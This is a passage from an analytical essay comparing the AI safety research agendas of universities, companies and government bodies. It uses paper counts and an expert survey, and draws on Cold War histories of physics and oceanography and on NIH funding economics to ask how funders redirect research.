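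*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research from five companies and six American universities. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 were about safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left research on ethics and bias largely to universities.

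The same study searched for papers on risky uses and effects of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These made up only 6% of the universities' generative AI papers and 4% of the companies'. After splitting credit for joint papers, it found 53 academic papers on misinformation and eight corporate ones, or about 1.5% of the universities' output and 0.5% of the companies'. Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, but the gap between the two groups is probably real.

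### What experts would fund

Papers show what researchers did, which may differ from what they think most needs doing. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 responded. They scored the areas they knew about from 1 to 5 on whether solving the problem would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion. They also scored whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The survey's ranking is based on the product of the two average scores.

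Predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25 (5 × 4.25). The next highest were tests of whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, tests for deception, monitoring AI agents, and tests of hacking ability. Theories of how machine learning works ranked near the bottom.

The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top item, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have been

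4.67 × 4.25 ≈ 19.8,

which would have put it third. The preference for practical testing over theory is better supported, because it shows up across many areas.

Only one of the survey's respondents reported working mainly for a government, yet the top of the list looks a lot like the agendas of the UK institute and CAISI. Experts outside government evidently also prioritise testing for dangerous capabilities. But the survey can't show that experts care little about bias, because it left out social research and its definition of importance favours disasters over harms spread across millions of small decisions.

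The respondents also thought some security problems were important but too hard to solve with the budget specified in the question. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and protecting the software supply chain scored 4.57 and 3. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for these problems. Governments could afford such programmes. AI Forge has a challenge on where AI components come from, but it began with much smaller projects that last a year.

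### The counts of 2026

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro and published in November 2026, reported a much larger count. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. It defined "safety" as work on highly capable systems and on risks such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and "ethics" as work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

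The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers grew from 318 (4.6%) to 1,213 (6.0%). Of the 2,182 safety papers over the whole period, 761 were about interpretability, 422 about red-teaming and 398 about alignment training, while 28 were about control, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

Those 28 papers cover problems that governments treat as urgent. The count understates how much research exists because it leaves out preprints, workshops and official reports, where much of this work appears. But it suggests that researchers do not yet routinely get papers on these subjects into leading conferences.

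The totals also depend heavily on what counts as safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) includes robustness and explainability, and counts 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* uses an even broader definition and counts 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with American authors alone. The ten organisations with the most articles in its count are mostly universities, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646, and none is a British or American government laboratory. If such laboratories are changing the field, it is probably not through the number of papers they write.

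### The agendas side by side

The table compares the groups on seven problems. Misuse testing measures how much AI helps people do harm. Adversarial robustness includes attacks on a model's safeguards. Alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual work on alignment, such as the proofs about debate. AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems could have interests that people ought to respect.

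For universities and companies, a problem is "central" if it accounts for at least 5% of the papers. The university column uses the 6,408 safety and ethics papers in Silva, some of which have company authors, and the company column uses the 80 papers in Delaney and colleagues. For a government body, a problem is central if it has its own agenda area, programme or team. A problem is "present" if the group does some work on it, perhaps as a partner in another agency's programme, and "absent" if it appears in none of the agendas, counts and projects discussed so far. Bias and social harms share a row, which is marked central only if both are priorities. The defence column covers DARPA, IARPA and the NSA.

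| Problem | Universities | Companies | UK institute | CAISI | Defence agencies | National laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse testing | Present | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Adversarial robustness | Central | Central | Central | Present | Central | Central |
| Formal guarantees | Present | Present | Present | Present | Central | Absent |
| Interpretability | Central | Central | Present | Present | Central | Absent |
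| Alignment theory | Present | Present | Central | Present | Present | Absent |
| Bias and social harms | Central | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AI welfare | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some entries in the table are less certain than others. CAISI has entries for formal guarantees, interpretability and alignment theory only because it is a partner in AI Forge. Alignment theory is central to the UK institute's agenda, but several of the people who wrote that part have left for Resolution. The 17 national laboratories have no common agenda for AI safety, so "absent" in their column may only mean that a project is small. The table counts CAISI's checks for censorship and propaganda in Chinese models as work on foreign influence, but a reader who considers propaganda a social harm would change CAISI's entry for social harms to "present". The universities'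 entry for AI welfare is based on a single paper.

The groups differ most on misuse testing and bias. Misuse testing is central for companies and all four kinds of government body, but the count of conference papers includes only 12 on dangerous capabilities and biological risk. Only universities make bias a priority.

### Decisions, opponents and secrets

A company has to decide whether to release a model, and its safety framework usually specifies which test results would stop the release. Silva notes that these frameworks mostly concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Two exceptions are NVIDIA's, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Ministers also need to know what a model can do. UK AISI lists "state awareness" as its first way to have an effect, followed by international protocols and technical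 help for companies. Test results are useful for all of these purposes, while a theory of how models learn may take years to affect any decision.

Academics have to publish, and interpretability suits them because they can often study it on small models. They seldom have an unreleased model to test or a weapons scientist to judge its answers. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments could evaluate national-security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. The need for such knowledge is a good reason for governments to do misuse testing, and it helps explain why so little of that testing appears at conferences.

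AI welfare is different because a company decides how to train and treat its models, and can raise the issue itself. None of the government bodies has yet been asked to make a decision that depends on whether AI systems have welfare.

The groups also worry about different opponents. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* observed that the renamed UK institute would limit itself to harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. This limit explains why bias was dropped from the agenda better than the severity of the harm does. In one of the best-known cases of algorithmic discrimination, a health programme referred too few Black patients for extra care. Nobody had attacked the programme, so a red team looking for an attacker's way in would have found nothing. Loss of control fits the pattern only if the AI system itself is the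 perpetrator, which is roughly how control researchers treat it.

These differences affect the evidence researchers collect. In Silva's count, 94% of safety papers used automated measurements, and about 1% studied people. Among ethics papers, about 10% studied people and 5% audited a system. A laboratory can measure in-house how often attacks on a model succeed, but it needs data on actual patients to find out who misses treatment.

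Differences in what each group may publish also distort the comparison. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, whereas a paper on defences may help attackers defeat them. A company might therefore do a lot of work on robustness but publish few papers about it. Commercial secrecy has a similar effect. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. The UK institute and the NSA keep part of their work secret for security reasons. The table is therefore most reliable for universities, which have the least reason to withhold their work.

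### Shared staff and shared lists

The columns are not independent. UK AISI says it hired its technical experts from leading industry and academic laboratories, and some of them brought their research problems with them, as Geoffrey Irving did with debate. The Alignment Project refers applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that developed AI control. Companies were present when DARPA settled its first 15 challenges. If a government agenda resembles a company's, the government may have copied it, or the same people may have written both.

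Researchers from all these groups have also drawn up lists together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has more than 100 contributors from companies, government institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries. The version that Singapore's AI safety institute released in July covers evaluating systems, assessing the risk of losing control, validating what a system is for, verifying that it meets its specification, and the effects of AI after release. Because the document is so broad, agreement on it is weaker evidence of a common agenda than agreement on how to divide a budget would be.

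The overlap makes some government claims that a problem has been neglected less convincing. Adversarial robustness, for example, is central in five of the six columns. A government can't easily claim to have discovered a problem that many others already study, but it can still contribute something, such as a realistic military test or a classified list of warning signs.

### Does security crowd out social harms?

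Critics of the security agenda often argue that money, talent and attention are limited, so whatever goes to speculative disasters cannot help people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. The renaming of the UK institute gave critics a concrete example, because ministers ruled out work on bias in the same announcement.

In Silva's figures, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled in five years and their share of all papers rose, which suggests that security had not already crowded out research on social harms. Safety papers grew faster, however. There were nine ethics papers for every safety paper in 2020 and slightly fewer than one in 2025. At the seven conferences that don't specialise in ethics, there were 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers in 2025. Ethics might have grown faster if safety had not been competing for researchers, but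 a count of papers can't settle that.

The figures are also too early to show the effect of the new government priorities. Britain dropped bias from the institute's remit in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department published its security list that June. Many of the papers at the 2025 conferences would have reported research already under way by then. The figures are better used as a baseline, and any loss would start to show in 2026.

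Kyle replied at the time that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. Universities were studying it too, since about two-thirds of the 4,226 ethics papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language. The AI Security Institute's security agenda has reduced its work on discrimination more than its work on social harm in general, some of which continues. In June 2026, for example, the institute released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether an AI system says it is an AI when a user asks.

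However, research on bias needs data as well as researchers. To learn whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some groups, outsiders would need records of how people use it. The companies have those records, and Strauss and colleagues argue that the risk of lawsuits gives them a reason not to share them. The companies' published test results don't make up for the missing records. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared seven leading models and found that only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of the common tests of fairness, security and similar qualities. Companies do test internally, but outsiders can't compare results that aren't published. Fairness is also hard to score in general, because a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic.

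The UK institute is well placed to study whether a model treats some groups of users worse. Its agenda includes a plan to analyse usage data with developers and the police to see how people seek help with crimes, and similar access could show such differences in treatment.

Dividing the work between safety and ethics also assumes that researchers in each field share their findings with the other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to assess 3,536 safety and ethics papers and found that 95.4% did not engage with the tensions between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The separation is less complete than these figures suggest, because about half of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found shared concerns about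 transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

Silva's findings on race show that research can bear on safety without being described as safety research. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, partly because, as the paper acknowledges, its definitions put most work on social bias under ethics. But of the 254 papers in either field that focused on race, a count that doesn't depend on those definitions, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The others included studies that found that two safety measures, toxic-language filters and alignment training, could harm speakers of African American English.

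The reply that somebody else covers bias is harder to defend here, because the people who build and test the safeguards are causing the problem. Some engineers object that ethics research makes demands too vague to build into a system, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. That objection has little force in this case, because a government tester that already runs thousands of prompts past a model's safeguards could rewrite harmless ones in several dialects and count how often the model refuses each version.

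## Whether a funder redirects a field or pays for what it would have done anyway

A government body can have unusual priorities for AI safety without changing anyone else's. To show that it changed other researchers' priorities, we need to know what they would have studied without it. Historians have argued over this question about American physics since the 1980s, and economists have more recently estimated how much money it takes to move a scientist to a different topic.

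### The dispute over American physics

In 1987 the historian Paul Forman traced the funding of American physics after the Second World War. Spending on basic research in physics had grown 25-fold in about 15 years, as Kaiser (2020) recounts in an MIT lecture. In 1949 defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for nuclear weapons, supplied 96% of the money for academic physics. The next year Congress created the National Science Foundation as a civilian source of funds, but by 1954 the defence share had reached 98%.

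Forman argued that the money had changed the character of physics as well as its size. In his view, physicists turned towards techniques and devices, such as masers (the microwave forerunners of lasers), and wrongly believed that they still controlled their own subject. At least one physicist worried about this at the time. According to *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023), Brueckner warned in a lecture at Georgetown that military research was pulling people away from fundamental problems. He also thought it made high-school teaching a less attractive career.

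Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990) that there had never been a "true basic physics" for the military to lure physicists away from. He also stressed that physicists advised the government on weapons, and that from 1951 they did so through a committee with access to the White House. They therefore helped to shape the programmes that paid them. Physics also became more varied in this period, with particle physics flourishing alongside microelectronics.

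Forman and Kevles disagree partly about what to compare Cold War physics with. Forman's complaint makes most sense if the alternative is a physics with similar support but no military aims, whereas Kevles has in mind a physics without the money. Suppose 60 of a field's 100 researchers work on fundamental questions. After a military patron arrives, the field grows to 1,000 researchers, 300 of them working on fundamental questions. Forman could point to the fall in their share from 60% to 30%, and Kevles to the fivefold increase in their number.

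The right comparison depends on the decision. A university that turns down a DARPA grant may lose the money, so Kevles's comparison is the relevant one. A government choosing whether to spend a fixed sum through DARPA or a civilian agency should use a comparison closer to Forman's. Both comparisons are hard to make when almost all the money comes from one kind of patron. Rogaway's figures on defence money in cryptography have a similar weakness, since they include no group of cryptographers who worked without it.

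Later historians looked at what individual physicists did. Bromberg (2006), in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*, found that physicists who worked on military devices were also pursuing fundamental questions in quantum optics, a favourite example for people who thought military money had distorted physics. Military agencies also paid for gravity experiments by Robert Dicke's group. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) suggests that the agencies thought such work was cheap and harmless, and wanted to stay in touch with people whose advice they might need. By contrast, Physics Today's *Cold War science* relates Benjamin Wilson's argument that the field of nonlinear optics grew out of hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers.

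The work of Dicke and the quantum opticians is good evidence that military money did not drive out fundamental physics. It is weaker evidence about the balance between subjects, because a few well-documented physicists may not be typical.

A funder that chooses the question may still get an answer it dislikes. *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* (Heyck and Kaiser, 2010) cites a military-funded project that interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Independent results are therefore poor evidence that a field's agenda is independent. The two are easy to confuse, partly because discussing a funder's influence invites accusations. Wolfe's *Defending Cold War Science* describes a meeting at which historians heard the phrase "Cold War social science" as a judgement on colleagues and mentors.

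### Sonar and giant squid

Oceanography offers a sharper contrast between two subjects within one field. The US Navy's research office was the only funder of American ocean research for several decades, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* in Issues in Science and Technology. In *Science on a Mission*, Oreskes (2020) asks what difference this made.

Navy funding advanced the study of deep-ocean circulation. Sonar was unreliable in the thermocline, the layer where water temperature changes rapidly with depth, because sound bends as it passes through, so the Navy paid oceanographers to study it. One result was the Stommel–Arons model, in which cold water sinks in a few places and rises slowly across the rest of the deep ocean. In their review of *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge report Oreskes's conclusion that the Navy had directed attention to something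 almost everyone else had ignored.

Marine biology did much worse. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* recounts that in 1965 Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin, a Navy-funded submersible, to study giant squid, but sea life was not a priority for the Navy. After the Cold War, oceanographers proposed to measure the ocean's warming by sending loud pulses of sound through it, and biologists objected that the noise might harm marine mammals. The oceanographers had little evidence to answer them with, because the Navy had had no reason to pay for research on how its technology affected animals.

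A reviewer for *Oceanography* took Oreskes's thesis to be that a funder's goals probably taint the results. But even if every paper on the thermocline was correct, marine biology could still have gone unstudied, and correct results on one question don't make up for neglecting another.

The growth and the neglect both match what the Navy needed, so the contrast between them is more informative than the amount of money spent. But this was not an experiment, so marine biology might have grown slowly for other reasons, and a second large patron might also have neglected some subjects.

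Oreskes also found that scientists' own accounts of what influenced them can be unreliable. Oceanographers used to joke about "bluewashing" their proposals, which meant exaggerating the work's value to the Navy. She argues that they later played down the Navy's role. Most histories of Alvin begin with curiosity about the sea floor, but the vessel spent its first three years on strategic missions, which her interviewees tended to leave out. If AI researchers behave similarly, they will overstate a funder's influence in their grant applications and understate it in their memoirs.

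### The price of a new topic

Economists try to avoid this problem by watching what scientists do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets researchers propose many of their own topics but also issues targeted calls, each with a stated subject and budget. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used responses to these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's work.

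Some calls are close to a scientist's earlier research and others are further away, and their budgets differ too. If scientists are equally likely to apply to a nearby call and to a distant one with more money, the extra money must just make up for the extra distance. In a simplified version, a call's appeal is

a ln M − b d,

where M is the money, d is the distance from the scientist's past work in standard deviations, and a and b measure how much each matters. When d goes up by 1, the appeal stays the same only if ln M goes up by b/a. An economist who estimates a and b from thousands of decisions therefore has a price for distance.

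Myers's 2018 working paper put the price of moving one standard deviation at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). In the simplified formula, that means b/a = ln 4, or about 1.39. It also implies a starting point of

$1 million ÷ (4 − 1) ≈ $333,000 a year.

Myers described one standard deviation as a qualitatively small difference in topic. The published version's abstract calls the cost "substantial" but gives no figure, so the rough size is safer to rely on than the exact multiple.

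Competition is one reason extra money has less effect than a funder might hope. If a $400,000 grant attracts five equally good applicants, it is worth $80,000 to each of them on average. If the funder quadruples the grant and ten apply, it is worth $160,000 to each, only twice as much. In Myers's model, scientists take their rivals into account.

The similarity between a call and a scientist's existing work mattered far more than money in decisions to apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A targeted call therefore mostly attracts scientists already doing similar work. That can be worth paying for, since Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. But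 redirecting a field is different, and Myers thought it would probably require "much larger, sustained" funding, in a passage Dinerstein quotes in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*

Getting researchers to change topic could cost a funder less in AI safety than in biology. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and animals, while a complexity theorist who takes up debate between AI systems mostly needs time to read. Some researchers would also switch for little money because they think the problem is urgent. But applicants who only relabel their existing work also appear to have switched, so a real change may cost more than applications suggest.

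All this concerns people who have already chosen a specialty, but the military's most lasting influence on physics may have come through students, who had not. Kaiser shows that after 1945 the number of new physics doctorates grew about twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined. An agency that wanted the same effect in AI safety would need grants that last as long as a doctorate, whereas AI Forge's projects last 12 months.

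### When the source or the rules change

Two American studies give better evidence of cause and effect because they can compare researchers affected by a change with others who were not. One, published in 2023 by Tania Babina and four co-authors, examined university researchers whose narrow fields had large, temporary cuts in federal funding. These researchers published less, and the lost papers tended to be the more basic ones. They also took out more patents, which more often belonged to private companies. Company money replaced some of the federal money, and the research became less open.

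The study compares each researcher with others whose fields weren't cut, so a general trend towards patenting can't explain the result. But it measures the effect of losing public money, and gaining it may not have the opposite effect. A new government grant for alignment might draw an academic away from company-funded work, or the academic might do both.

The other study is about access to research mice. In the late 1990s NIH negotiated agreements that made it easier for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice, which had been under restrictive patent terms. Fiona Murray and four co-authors compared follow-up research on these mice with research on engineered mice that the agreements did not cover. Research on the newly accessible mice increased, and much of the increase came from researchers trying a wider range of new directions.

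In this case, NIH changed what people studied without choosing their topics. An unreleased AI model is like a restricted mouse in that its owner can decide who uses it and on what terms. The analogy isn't perfect, because free access to the mice made research more varied, whereas a government that offers access to a model for a particular purpose might make research narrower.

### A test for AI safety

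Similar comparisons could provide evidence about an AI safety funder. The best comparison group for grant winners is applicants who narrowly missed out. They also wanted to do the work and reviewers rated them about as highly, so later differences between the groups are more likely to come from the grant.

A researcher would classify each person's papers before and after the award. Suppose alignment made up 20% of the winners' papers before it and 60% afterwards. The grant seems to have raised the share by 40 percentage points. But if the near-miss group went from 20% to 45% over the same period, the estimated effect is

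(60 − 20) − (45 − 20) = 15 points.

The other 25 points would probably have happened anyway, because the whole field was moving.

The classification has to be based on the content of the work, since titles and abstracts are the easiest parts to relabel. Readers who don't know which papers had funding could judge what question each one answers and what would count as a solution. References would also help, because a statistician who has really taken up a new problem should start citing different people.

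For Britain's Alignment Project, the comparison would be between the 60 winners and the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out. These numbers are small. If 60% of the winners and 40% of the others were still working on alignment two years after the grants ended, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 60 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.10.

A gap of 20 points would therefore be barely distinguishable from chance. The study might easily miss an effect of five or ten points, though an effect of that size could still be worth the money.

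A small difference between funded and rejected applicants would also be hard to interpret. In 2011 Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared successful and unsuccessful applications for standard NIH grants, worth about $1.7 million each. Winning a grant led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. They suggested that rejected applicants found money elsewhere. Rejected applicants in AI safety can turn to companies or to a philanthropic funder such as Coefficient Giving, so a study would have to record their later funding. Otherwise researchers could conclude that funding doesn't affect whether a problem gets studied, when several funders were willing to support the work.

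Even a perfect comparison of winners and losers would miss the effect of the call for proposals, which may itself change the agenda. Some of the Alignment Project's unsuccessful applicants may have become interested in alignment while writing their proposals. If winners and losers both moved towards alignment, the gap between them would understate the programme's effect. Measuring that effect would also require a comparison with researchers in the same disciplines who never applied.

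Researchers on temporary visas could serve as a comparison group for AI Forge, because its citizenship rule stops them from leading a project. They faced the same trends in the field as eligible colleagues at the same universities. The comparison would be imperfect, since they might still join a colleague's team and may differ in age and career stage, but it would be better than comparing applicants with the whole field.

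The strongest evidence that a funder has made a lasting change is work that continues after the money stops. It is too early for that evidence, because the Alignment Project made its awards only in February 2026 and AI Forge had named no winners by late November. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly counts of applications, institutions and papers. Researchers can use these counts as a baseline, but can't use them to separate a funder's effect from the growth of the field.

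The funders could make a later study much easier by starting now to keep every proposal and reviewer's score, ask applicants for permission to follow their publications, and say in advance which outcome they will measure. None of this would require them to publish the names of rejected applicants.

### Where grants are a small part of the money

Even a good study of grants might miss most of a government's influence on AI safety. Defence-related agencies supplied nearly all the money for academic physics in the 1950s, and the Navy was almost the only funder of oceanography. No government safety programme supplies a comparable share of its field's money. Frontier companies spend billions of dollars a year on research and computing. The Alignment Project has £27 million, roughly $36 million, to spend over several years, and that total would be about 0.7% of a $5 billion annual company budget.

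A few million pounds would be a negligible part of a company's spending, but it could plausibly double the number of academics working in a small specialty such as the theory of debate. However, other funders can also easily support a specialty that small, as Coefficient Giving did with its grant to Resolution.

Elsewhere, access, standards and hiring may matter more than grants, because an agency can use them to influence research without outspending a company. An academic with plenty of money can't study an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. DES, a US government encryption standard, occupied cryptographers in many countries whom the government never paid. A government institute that hires one senior researcher from a company may gain a whole line of research, although a company or nonprofit can later hire that person away.

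Setting standards and hiring researchers have drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. Academics can't study a secret standard, such as the NSA's threshold for cyber abilities, the way they could study DES. Hiring adds to one group by taking from another, so a new team at a government institute may partly be an existing university or company team with a new funder.

Access is the easiest of the three to test, because it is often scarce. If AI Forge, which gives teams access to advanced models, had more good proposals than places, DARPA could choose by lottery among proposals that reviewers rated equally. If the winning and losing teams then studied different problems, that would be strong evidence that access caused the difference. To separate the effect of access from that of money, DARPA could give some of the losing teams the same grant without the models.

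The effect of a standard is harder to measure, since an agency can't publish one for only half of a field. Researchers could instead check whether groups that neither receive nor want government money start using an official definition of a problem soon after it appears. They would also need to check the years before publication. If those groups were already moving towards that definition, the agency may have written down a consensus that the field had reached without it.
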